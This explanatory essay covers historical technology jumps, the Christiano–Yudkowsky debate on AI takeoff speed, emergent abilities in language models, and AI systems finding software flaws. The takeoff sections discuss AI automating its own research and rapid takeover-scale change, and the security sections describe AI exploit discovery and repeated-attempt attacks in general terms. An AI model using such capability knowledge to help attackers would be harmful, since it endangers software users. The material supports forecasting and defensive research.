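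Some of the jumps came from steady progress on something else. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but they couldn't set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' first plane could already reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the best ocean liner in 1909. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so sixteen years of improvement in aeroplane speed appeared in the record all at once.

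Missiles were an even starker case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it must start out very fast, at about 7,000 knots by Grace's rough calculation. The fastest planes in the record at the time flew at under 300 knots. Any missile that crossed the ocean would therefore far exceed the speed record, and anyone who had plotted rocket speeds in the early 1950s could have predicted the jump. Counting only finished runs of the 32-step network attack hides earlier progress in the same way.

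### The Atlantic telegraph

Before 1858 a message took more than a week to cross the Atlantic, because it went by ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* expresses the speed of a 140-character message in knots, as though the telegraph were a very fast boat. The calculation for the first cable is as follows:

- Past rate: the fastest ships went from 10.98 knots in 1841 to 14.15 knots in 1856, a gain of about 0.21 knots a year.
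- New progress: the cable managed the equivalent of 455 knots. The extra 441 knots were worth about 2,085 years at the old rate.
- Time elapsed since the last record: about 2 years.
- Size of the jump: about 2,083 years, close to the 2,085 that AI Impacts published.

The figure of two thousand years assumes that ship speeds rose in a straight line. Speeds over those 15 years fit steady growth of 1.7% a year just as well, and on that trend the same cable was only about 200 years ahead. The cable counts as a large jump on either trend, but the two-thousand-year figure depends too much on the choice of trend to be taken literally.

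The cable was also barely usable. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting to President Buchanan took 16 hours to send, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). The signals were so weak that operators had to keep confirming and repeating them. A steamship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after around six weeks and about 400 messages, when an engineer raised the voltage to improve the signal and destroyed the insulation.

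The 1858 cable showed that a transatlantic cable could work, but the next working one came eight years later. The American businessman Cyrus Field led both projects. The way the 1858 cable failed seems to have put investors off. Grace relays an account in which the public lost confidence after the failure and Field could not raise the money to try again until 1864. His next cable snapped in 1865 after more than a thousand miles, and the end sank. The attempt of July 1866 gave the two continents a lasting connection.

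AI Impacts counts that second cable as a jump of 1,335 years, measured against a trend that already includes the first. If we leave out the 1858 cable because it failed, we have to compare the 1866 cable with ships, and its lead grows to about 167,000 years on the straight line or 450 on the exponential. Counting only a lasting success therefore moves the date by eight years and changes the size of the jump far more. A historian of engineering would probably choose August 1858, but a cotton merchant would choose July 1866 because he needed the Liverpool price every morning.

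### What the list can't tell us

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust jump. The researchers went looking for jumps, and took suggestions of things that people already thought had been abrupt. AI Impacts therefore calls its figures a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. Nobody has yet measured how common they are in a random sample of technologies.

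The size of a jump depends as much on the measure as on the technology. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the previous trend in explosive power for a given weight, but not clearly ahead in explosive power per dollar. The size of a jump also depends on the curve used to describe the trend. British warships grew at an accelerating pace that fits a hyperbola, a curve that climbs ever more steeply towards a particular date. The *Great Eastern* was 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve, but 400 years ahead of the usual exponential.

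The data also contain ordinary mistakes. A January 2023 note on AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) warns of errors that the group had not corrected, though they probably don't affect its conclusion that there was no jump. Grace expected many details to change under closer study, but said she would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries. That seems fair for most of them, since it's hard to imagine a correction that would remove nuclear weapons, for example.

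The study is more useful for showing where jumps occur. The researchers separated a product's main purpose from other features that may be good to have, such as a ship's size. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the less robust ones, while six trends that came closer to measuring a product's main purpose averaged 0.3. The *Great Eastern* set a record for ship size, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, compared with about a mile for the previous record known to the researchers, but it carried a small payload and could not hit anything smaller than a city. Few people had been trying to break either record, which may be why both were broken by so much.

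### Whether progress speeds up afterwards

Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those, a change coincided with a jump. Grace inferred that people should expect further rapid progress after seeing a jump, but warned that this was a quick observation that needed checking.

The inference is weaker than it sounds. Fourteen of the fifteen trends that changed pace also had a jump at the time, but that doesn't show how often a change of pace follows a jump. The study found 88 jumps in all, far more than its changes of pace, so most jumps probably didn't lead to a lasting change. The first points after a change of slope can also be counted as a jump.

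Progress after a jump varied a great deal from case to case. The airspeed record had been rising by 16 miles an hour each year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, beat it by a wide margin. After that, it rose by 129 miles an hour each year. Jet-powered cars increased the growth of the land speed record from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour per year, but AI Impacts notes that the record then did not change for 27 years from 1970. The Egyptians followed Djoser's pyramid with four taller ones in about a century, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Shipbuilders took about forty years to produce a larger ship than the *Great Eastern*.

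### Superconductors after 1986

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only when it is very cold. Mercury, the first superconductor discovered, must be below 4.2 K (4.2 degrees above absolute zero). Over the next 75 years the record temperature rose slowly to a little under 30 K, and the accepted theory seemed to limit it to about that level. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, who had spent three years testing oxides instead of the usual metal alloys, reported a ceramic that worked at around 35 K.

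The table combines figures from AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* with the later records at ordinary pressure from ASME's *Pressure Quenching Superconductors*.

| Year | Elements combined with copper and oxygen | Record | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Lanthanum, barium | 35 K | 26 |
| 1987 | Yttrium, barium | 93 K | 140 |
| 1987 | Bismuth, calcium, strontium | 105 K | 10 |
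| 1993 | Mercury, barium, calcium | 133 K | – |
| 2026 | Mercury, barium, calcium | 151 K | – |

From 1911 to 1986, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by about 0.41 K a year. In early 1987, a year after the first ceramic superconductor, a second one raised the record by 58 K. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken about 141 years.

The second column shows why others could follow so quickly. Once Bednorz and Müller had shown that a copper oxide could do this, other groups kept the copper and oxygen and tried different metals with them. They could make a sample by grinding powders together and baking them, with equipment that materials laboratories already had. Samples that superconducted at 93 K or above could be tested in liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 K and costs far less than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors needed.

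This is much closer to a real cascade than anything in the history of the mile. The later materials were variations on the first one, and it is hard to think of a common cause that would have led several laboratories to copper oxides within two years, after nobody had looked at them seriously for 75. Belief may have mattered too, since experts here, unlike in running, had a respectable theory that implied superconductivity at such high temperatures was impossible. But Bednorz and Müller supplied the proof and the recipe together, so we can't say how much the proof alone would have helped other laboratories.

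Progress then slowed. Grace puts the record at about 125 K by 1988, and after 1993 it stayed at 133 K for more than thirty years. Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* describes how researchers there and at the University of Houston broke it. They squeezed a sample to about 300 times the pressure at the bottom of the ocean, then released the pressure so fast that the atoms had no time to return to their usual arrangement.

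AI Impacts calculates that the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 K a year before the first ceramics and 5.7 K a year after them, which looks like a change of slope, but with the later figures it looks more like a jump that took seven years. Between 1993 and 2026 the record at ordinary pressure rose by 18 K, or 0.55 K a year, hardly faster than before 1986. It was about 230 years ahead of the old trend in 1993 and is about 240 years ahead now. (Under extreme pressure, other materials superconduct close to room temperature, so a record that ignores pressure has kept rising.) Researchers who followed up the original discovery had found the easy variations within a few years, and it gave them little help after that.

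### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-known argument about AI progress is between two safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had been arguing for abrupt change for many years when Christiano made the case for continuous progress in February 2018. They call this the question of "takeoff speed", meaning how quickly change happens once AI gets close to human ability.

Under Christiano's proposed test, takeoff is slow if world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than recent growth, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and at recent rates the world economy takes more than twenty years to double.

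Christiano's main argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so with many people trying, somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already be powerful enough to transform the economy and the balance of military power. The most capable systems would therefore arrive in a world that weaker ones had already changed. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says the dispute is mostly about this earlier period, before anyone has built a powerful general AI.

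AI Impacts' history partly supports him. Jumps were rare in the trends that came closest to measuring what people wanted from a product, and most common in features that nobody was pushing hard to improve. A company that can earn billions from a partly capable AI has a strong incentive to build one on the way to a better one.

Yudkowsky's best counterexample is humans. Our brains are not very different from those of chimpanzees, and the two lines separated recently in evolutionary terms, yet only humans built cities and went to the Moon. If intelligence works like that, a modest improvement in design may take a system from achieving almost nothing to achieving nearly everything. Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for a half-developed talent for technology, whereas AI companies aim directly at useful abilities and will pick up partial gains as they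 go.

Once AI systems can do AI research, they can help build better AI researchers, and this feedback loop might fit years of progress into months or weeks. Sarma and colleagues set out the gradualist answer that AI will speed up research slightly before it does so modestly, and modestly before it does so dramatically. They also give the reply that all of those stages could pass inside one laboratory before the outside world sees much of them. Others expect shortages of hardware, data or ideas to hold progress back however much of the research is automated.

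In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in writing and in several hours of live chat. Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's claim that a slow takeoff means that AI has a larger effect sooner. He said that "sooner" there means relative to the arrival of superintelligence, whose date depends on who is right. He also doubted that the economy would give much warning, because regulation and bureaucracy would keep weaker systems, even very clever ones, from doubling output. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes a related point that doesn't depend on regulation. If AI starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows steadily faster than the rest, total output will barely move until AI is close to dominating the economy, then rise sharply. This could count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test even though the technology had advanced gradually.

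Both men were less certain than the labels suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. The two had trouble finding near-term predictions they disagreed on, although they did agree on a bet about the mathematical olympiad.

In 2018, Katja Grace examined the arguments for a jump in AI. She found none of them strong enough to raise the chance much above the low rate for technology in general, though she regarded the question as open. She pointed out that feedback loops are common and rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything else, so people who expect one to cause a jump in AI need to show why it would be different. Her answer to the argument from human evolution was much the same as Christiano's. The historical study then changed her view slightly, and in 2020 she wrote that jumps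 were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

Trends have a further weakness as evidence, even when they hold. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, accepts that steady lines on graphs often continue for another year or two. But the graph doesn't show what level on the line corresponds to an important change in the real world. Transatlantic flight partly illustrates this. The range of aeroplanes was improving year by year, but someone still had to work out that 1,600 miles was the range that mattered. A map was enough to work that out, but nobody has an equivalent for AI.

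Continuous progress may also be too fast for governments to respond to. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to doing all of them. Systems well beyond human ability follow within another year. The model has no sudden jumps, but for a government that needs four years to pass a law, the effect would be almost the same as a jump.

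The history of superconductors could support either man's view. A slightly worse version came first, as Christiano would expect, and it worked at up to 35 K, only modestly above the old record. The next one reached 93 K about a year later, which was a much larger jump.

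## Abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow

Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about machines that nobody had built, but people could soon measure how the abilities of language models changed with size. Companies trained the same design at several sizes and gave each model the same tests. On many tests, the larger models did steadily better. On others, every model up to a certain size did no better than guessing, and then a larger one did well.

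### The claim of 2022

The models discussed here are long obsolete. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not. They argued that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), counts 137 abilities on their list.

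One ability that seemed to appear suddenly was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until the one with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Google's LaMDA improved at 68 billion. Another was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI suspected a flaw in the model's design. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion without the redesign OpenAI had suggested. Nobody had trained these models specifically for such tasks, and Anthropic later said it hadn't specifically trained Mythos Preview to write exploits either.

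These jumps are between model sizes and aren't necessarily sudden in time. PaLM's score on Word in Context jumped between its 62-billion-parameter and 540-billion-parameter versions, the larger of which took about ten times as much computing to train. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth in computing for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. The two PaLM results therefore show that the ability arrived somewhere within 17 months' worth of growth, but not how abruptly.

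### Scoring all or nothing

A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blamed the scoring. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and many tests give credit only if every token is right. If p is the chance of getting one token right and the answer has L tokens, then roughly:

p = exp(−loss)

chance that the whole answer is right = p^L

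average number of wrong tokens = L(1 − p)

The loss measures how little probability the model gave to the correct token, and models are trained to reduce it. In an invented example, each answer has five digits, with one token per digit, and the loss halves each time the model becomes ten times larger.

| Parameters | Loss per digit | One digit right | All five right | Digits wrong on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
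| 0.1 billion | 2.4 | 9% | under 0.001% | 4.5 |
| 1 billion | 1.2 | 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 10 billion | 0.6 | 55% | 5% | 2.3 |
| 100 billion | 0.3 | 74% | 22% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 billion | 0.15 | 86% | 47% | 0.7 |

The number of wrong digits falls fairly evenly, while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero for two rows and then rises sharply, much as in the 32-step network attack. The formula treats the digits as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false, but they found that the formula fitted the published curves well enough.

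Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models from the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When only fully correct answers counted, accuracy showed the familiar sudden rise as the models grew. The researchers then counted how many tokens someone would have to change, add or remove to correct each of the same outputs. On that measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

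They also made the tests longer. The one-billion-parameter model in the table gets about one answer in 400 completely right, so on a test of 50 questions it would probably score zero and look incapable. With more questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance. There were also large gaps between the model sizes. The second-largest model had 6.7 billion parameters and the largest had 175 billion, a 26-fold difference over which gradual improvement could easily look sudden.

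Most other companies' models were not open to outsiders, so the team used published results for them from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Of its 39 preferred scoring rules, only four appeared in the hand-labelled cases of emergence, and two of those accounted for over 92% of the cases. One gives credit only for an exact match with the expected text, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench used those two rules, since widely used rules would account for many of the cases anyway. Better evidence comes from LaMDA, whose outputs were public. On tasks where its scores had jumped, the jump disappeared when the team switched to the Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the probability the model assigned to each option.

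Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no sudden abilities in image models, so they tried to create the appearance of some by changing how they scored the models. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the pictures rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that read handwritten characters also improved steadily, but the improvement looked sudden when the team gave credit only for reading several characters in a row correctly.

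In an article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, Schaeffer suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about emergent abilities. The paper is more cautious, saying that some reported cases appear to be mirages but that large models may still have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea.

### Jumps that survive a gradual measure

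If scoring fully explained the sudden changes, they should all disappear under a measure that gives partial credit. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same text, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters. When they plotted test scores against training loss instead of size, models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model with long training matched a larger one with the same loss. This helps explain why the sizes in the 2022 list didn't hold for later models. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model soon beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

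On eight of the twelve sets of questions, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese exam and two versions of a set of school maths problems, the models did no better than guessing until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, a threshold that applies only to this training text. Du and colleagues then checked the two exams with gradual measures. The trend in the probability that the models gave to the correct option also changed at the threshold. Beyond it the scores climbed gradually, so on this scale the slope changed but the scores didn't jump.

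The Brier score, which had made LaMDA's jumps disappear, began to improve before the threshold, while accuracy on MMLU was still at 25%. Du and colleagues say this need not mean progress on the task, and arithmetic supports them. Their version of the score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to a question's four options, so lower is better. A model that puts 100% on an option chosen at random averages 1.5, while one that puts 25% on every option scores 0.75. The second model has half the error, though neither does better than chance at picking the right answer. A smooth Brier curve may therefore show only that larger models are less often confidently wrong.

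Even the loss is an unreliable guide to particular abilities. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). The other 28 include tasks on which larger models did worse, scores that went up and down, and results too noisy to interpret, so they should not all be read as sudden breakthroughs. One set of common-sense questions produced an erratic curve in one study and a smooth one in another, which used a different number of answer choices, among other changes. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), reviewing this work, concludes that choosing measures carefully removes some of the irregularity but not all of it.

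### The same training with different luck

Researchers usually train only one model at each size because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes chance details such as the parameters' starting values. In one experiment, they trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

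At many model sizes, the training runs split into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not. As size increased, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common score jumped once successes outnumbered failures. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst digit instead of as right or wrong. Luck does not explain one other abrupt change. No run succeeded below a certain number of layers, but some did very well at that number.

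Suppose that the chance of learning a skill is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive model sizes, and that a company trains one model of each size. There is a 54% chance that its chart of the results will show a clean jump from failure to success, at a size that depends on luck, and a 39% chance that a larger model will lack the skill when a smaller one has it. The company would see the gradual rise from 20% to 80% only if it trained many models of each size, which nobody does with the largest ones.

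The evidence from more realistic models is thinner. Zhao and colleagues took a small Qwen2.5 model from Alibaba, reset part of its top layers and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, some runs scored close to zero on MMLU and others scored 25% or more. But guessing also gives 25%, so the groups differed mainly in whether the model had relearned to answer in the multiple-choice format.

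*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks inside models to find when they learn. It uses Pythia, a family of small open models trained from ten random seeds at each size, with copies saved throughout training. In one task, the model is given a sequence of numbers, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. The probability it assigned to the right number stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Some of the smallest models never learned the task. At each size from 160 million parameters up, all ten models learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

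The sudden rise coincided with a change in attention, the part of the model that determines which earlier tokens affect the next one. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 components from just after the rise and put them into the copy from just before it, which recovered most of the improvement. Since researchers can produce the jump early by changing the model's internals, the scoring method probably doesn't explain it. However, each of these tests used a single prompt, and the largest model had only 410 million parameters.

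The overall loss could fall smoothly even if individual skills arrive in jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a hypothesis by Eric Michaud and others that text contains many separate subtasks, and that larger networks learn more of them. An average over thousands of small jumps at different times would look smooth. In an artificial puzzle that Baherwani and colleagues built from 16 separate rules, the total loss fell in visible steps as the model learned the rules one by one. If the hypothesis is right, both sides of the 2022–23 argument were describing the same process at different levels of detail.

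A skill can also come and go. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that some behaviours switched abruptly back and forth during training, even on a measure that can show gradual change, while scores on ten common sets of questions stayed stable. The result of a single test could therefore depend on when in training it was run.

### Seeing an ability coming

An abrupt change need not be a surprise if an earlier sign announces it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for such a sign in models that were still guessing. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. Snell and colleagues found that it brings an ability out in weaker models than usual, and that more examples bring it out in weaker models still. They described the scores with two equations:

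score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

E = k(log D)^α + C

B is roughly the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A is how fast it rises after that. The second equation describes how E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples, with k, α and C estimated from the data. To predict when a model will manage the task without fine-tuning, they set D to the handful of examples a user would put in the prompt.

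Using only models with 3 billion parameters, they predicted the point at which the ability would appear on four sets of questions, then checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion. All four were close. The method still worked using models trained with about a quarter of the computing needed for the ability to appear on MMLU and the school maths problems, and about half on the other two sets. If the computing used for training grows fivefold a year, that gives 10 or 11 months' warning for the first two and 5 or 6 for the others. Training methods also become two to six times more efficient each year, according to Bengio and colleagues, which would cut the warning to about two to eight months.

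Larger models already had all four abilities, so these predictions were of known results. Snell and colleagues also tried a harder programming test that every version of Meta's LLaMA 2 failed, and predicted success at around 325 billion parameters. The largest version had 70 billion, so they could not check this prediction. The method also works only for abilities that someone has already thought of and collected examples of. For abilities that have already begun to show, OpenAI had managed to predict performance across a thousandfold increase in computing.

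Another approach is to watch for the components a skill is built from. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical settings and different seeds. The skill was again continuing a repeated sequence, which depends on a component that looks back at the previous token. The order in which the models formed this component almost perfectly predicted the order in which they learned the skill (a rank correlation of 0.977), typically with 15% of training still to go before the skill appeared. Howe then designed an artificial language in which looking back one token is useful for other reasons, and blocked the skill. The component's formation gave a false alarm in all ten runs, while a stricter test that covered more of the mechanism gave none. Howe limits the claim to small models and to skills whose workings researchers already understand,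 which excludes most of the abilities that worry governments.

Bengio and colleagues, writing in February 2026 with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, say that particular abilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. They add that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are and don't yet know whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. Their example is that models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. This jump came from a new way of using the models, so a chart of training loss would not have shown it.

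Work published since then has strengthened the case that small models learn some skills abruptly. Nobody has shown whether the same is true of dangerous abilities in the largest models. Those abilities may combine hundreds of smaller skills, in which case they might arrive more gradually, or only once the model has learned the last skill. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives a change of measure, of test questions and of prompt, and if someone can identify the mechanism. The claim about GPT-3's arithmetic fails when the measure changes. Pythia's skill with repeated sequences still appears abruptly under a different measure, and its mechanism has been identified, but the skill has little practical value by itself.

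### When the whole answer has to be right

A useful ability may appear suddenly even where the underlying measure improves smoothly. An exploit, for example, either works or doesn't, and an accountant who needs a total of 11,250 has no use for 91,250, although four of its five digits are correct. Counting wrong digits also gives 91,250 the same score as 11,251, which is off by only one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is partly about what a score means for mastery of the task, not just about the shape of a formula. Snell and colleagues note that the measure people care about may itself be all or nothing.

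In such cases exact scoring is the right way to date the ability, because it shows when a user could first rely on the answer. In the invented table, the 10-billion-parameter model is useless to someone who needs at least one sum in five to be right, while the next model is usable. That change is real, even though anyone who had plotted the loss could have predicted it.

Exact scoring is a poor way to predict future performance, though. Someone who saw only the whole-answer scores in the first two rows, both close to zero, would have no reason to expect 22% two rows later. Exact scoring also misleads when unfinished work has value. A programmer can often repair a program that fails its tests, and a human expert could take over a network attack that a model abandoned at step 28 of 32. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that the best measure depends on what people want, and they knew of no research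 on whether people judge answers as all or nothing.

The most serious mistake is to treat a score of zero as inability when attempts are easy to repeat and check. A model that produces a working exploit once in 400 tries on average would probably score zero on a 50-question test. But an attacker who can run and check every attempt automatically would have about a 95% chance of getting a working exploit within 1,200 tries.

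## Finding software flaws, and which first success counts

Four times between August 2025 and April 2026, people announced an "inflection point" or a "watershed moment" in the automatic discovery of software flaws, each time about a different AI system. Other developers had been announcing firsts since 2016. The table lists eight candidates for the first success, and its last column matches each to one of the five dates for a milestone, which range from first demonstration to widespread use.

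| When | System | What was new | What people did | Date it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Mayhem and six rivals, Cyber Grand Challenge | Machines found and patched flaws on their own | Wrote special software and planted flaws in it | First demonstration, in artificial conditions |
| October 2024 | Google's Big Sleep | An AI agent found an exploitable memory flaw in widely used software | Gave it recent code changes to start from | First demonstration |
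| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | A model on general sale found a subtle flaw in Linux | Chose the code and the type of flaw, then sifted the output of 100 runs | General availability, for experts |
| 2025 | XBOW | An AI system topped a US ranking of flaw-hunters | Chose the targets and reviewed every report | Reliable performance, on websites |
| August 2025 | Seven finalists, AI Cyber Challenge | AI systems found most of the planted flaws, and 18 others, in real software | Planted the test flaws but gave no help during the contest | Affordable performance |
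| January 2026 | AISLE | One company's system found all 12 flaws in an OpenSSL security release | Reported the flaws; OpenSSL's maintainers checked them | Reliable performance, on one project |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | A general-purpose model found over 500 serious flaws with little prompting | Validated the flaws | General availability |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | A general-purpose model found thousands of serious flaws | Wrote a short prompt and checked the worst flaws before reporting them | Start of widespread use, by about 50 organisations |

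### Firsts with conditions attached

At the Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, seven machines searched for and patched flaws in programs written for the event. In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), the programme manager, Mike Walker, called the result a "clear proof of principle" and compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a tournament against human teams. Walker said that any result except last place "would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem came last, though at times it was ahead of some of the human teams.

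The next entry in the table came eight years later and used a language model. Big Sleep is an AI agent that can read code, run a program and examine what happens when it crashes. Google Project Zero (2024), a Google team that looks for software flaws, announced that Big Sleep had found one in SQLite, a widely used database program. The team reported the flaw in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the flaw reached an official release. The announcement followed on 1 November, according to IT Brew (2024).

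Google said only that it believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. Without the word "exploitable", the date moves to August 2024, when AI systems in the semifinal of DARPA's next contest found a different SQLite flaw (DARPA, 2024). Google also acknowledged that AI tools had already found other types of flaws, according to ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability*. Adding conditions also produces new firsts. In July 2025, Google Cloud announced what it believed was the first use of an AI agent to stop attackers who were about to exploit a flaw.

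The semifinal did influence Big Sleep's choice of target. Google's researchers chose SQLite because a contest team had found a flaw in it. But they already had the agent and had been testing it on small programs with known flaws.

The researchers were modest about the result. People had picked out recent changes to SQLite's code and asked the agent to look for related mistakes, which is easier than searching with no starting point. Fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and waits for a crash, had missed this flaw partly because the usual test setups left out the relevant code or used an older version of it. When the researchers ran a fuzzer on the right version, it still found nothing in 150 hours of processor time. Even so, they thought a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. They called their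 results minor compared with the "dramatic step-change" that had come with AFL, a fuzzer that was already finding SQLite flaws in 2015.

### A hundred runs at a time

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) tested whether o3 could find a flaw he had already found by hand in the part of Linux that shares files over a network. He gave the model about 3,300 lines of code, told it which type of flaw to look for, and ran the test 100 times, which anyone with an OpenAI account could have paid to do. The model found the flaw in 8 runs and gave 28 false reports. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never did.

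Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code. It found the original flaw in only one run out of 100, but another report described a similar flaw that he hadn't known about, and that discovery made the news. He estimated that there were about 50 useless reports for every good one. The date of the discovery also depended partly on luck, because a flaw that turns up on average once in 100 runs has a 37% chance of not turning up in the next 100.

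XBOW, a security start-up, tested its system on HackerOne, where companies invite outsiders to report flaws in their websites and products. The system reached the top of the US ranking after submitting nearly 1,060 reports. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives outcomes for 886 of them. Companies had accepted 433, marked 208 as duplicates of earlier reports, and marked 245 as "informative" or "not applicable", which usually means that nothing needed fixing. This tally doesn't support XBOW's statement that the companies confirmed every submission. The results are still far better than one good report in fifty, though XBOW's staff reviewed every report before submitting it and, the company's founder told CyberScoop, chose the targets. A high rank also partly reflects volume, and XBOW could scan thousands of sites at once.

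### August 2025

The final of the AI Cyber Challenge removed most of the human help. The rules strictly prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), which came second. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software totalling 54 million lines. Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws, or 86%, compared with 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. These figures come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which puts the average cost per task at about $152. Four of the teams released their systems for anyone to use on the day of DARPA's announcement.

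DARPA announced the results on 8 August. According to the start-up AISLE, its system found three previously unknown flaws between 9 and 16 August in OpenSSL, software that encrypts a large share of internet traffic. AISLE can't have built its system in response to a result announced the day before. Better language models are a more likely explanation for both successes, so this looks like a common cause rather than a cascade.

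AISLE's better-known success came in January 2026, when OpenSSL fixed 12 flaws at once, all of which AISLE had found. Some had been in the code for decades. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* rates one as high severity, one as moderate and ten as low, and credits an outside researcher jointly for the moderate one. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes AISLE as saying it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws with 2025 identifiers. That share depends on how hard others looked, but finding flaws for release after release is better evidence of reliability than any single discovery.

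On 5 February, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model that ordinary customers could buy and use to find software flaws in bulk. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that it had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software, which people at Anthropic validated before reporting them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic then ran the model on Firefox and it found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025.

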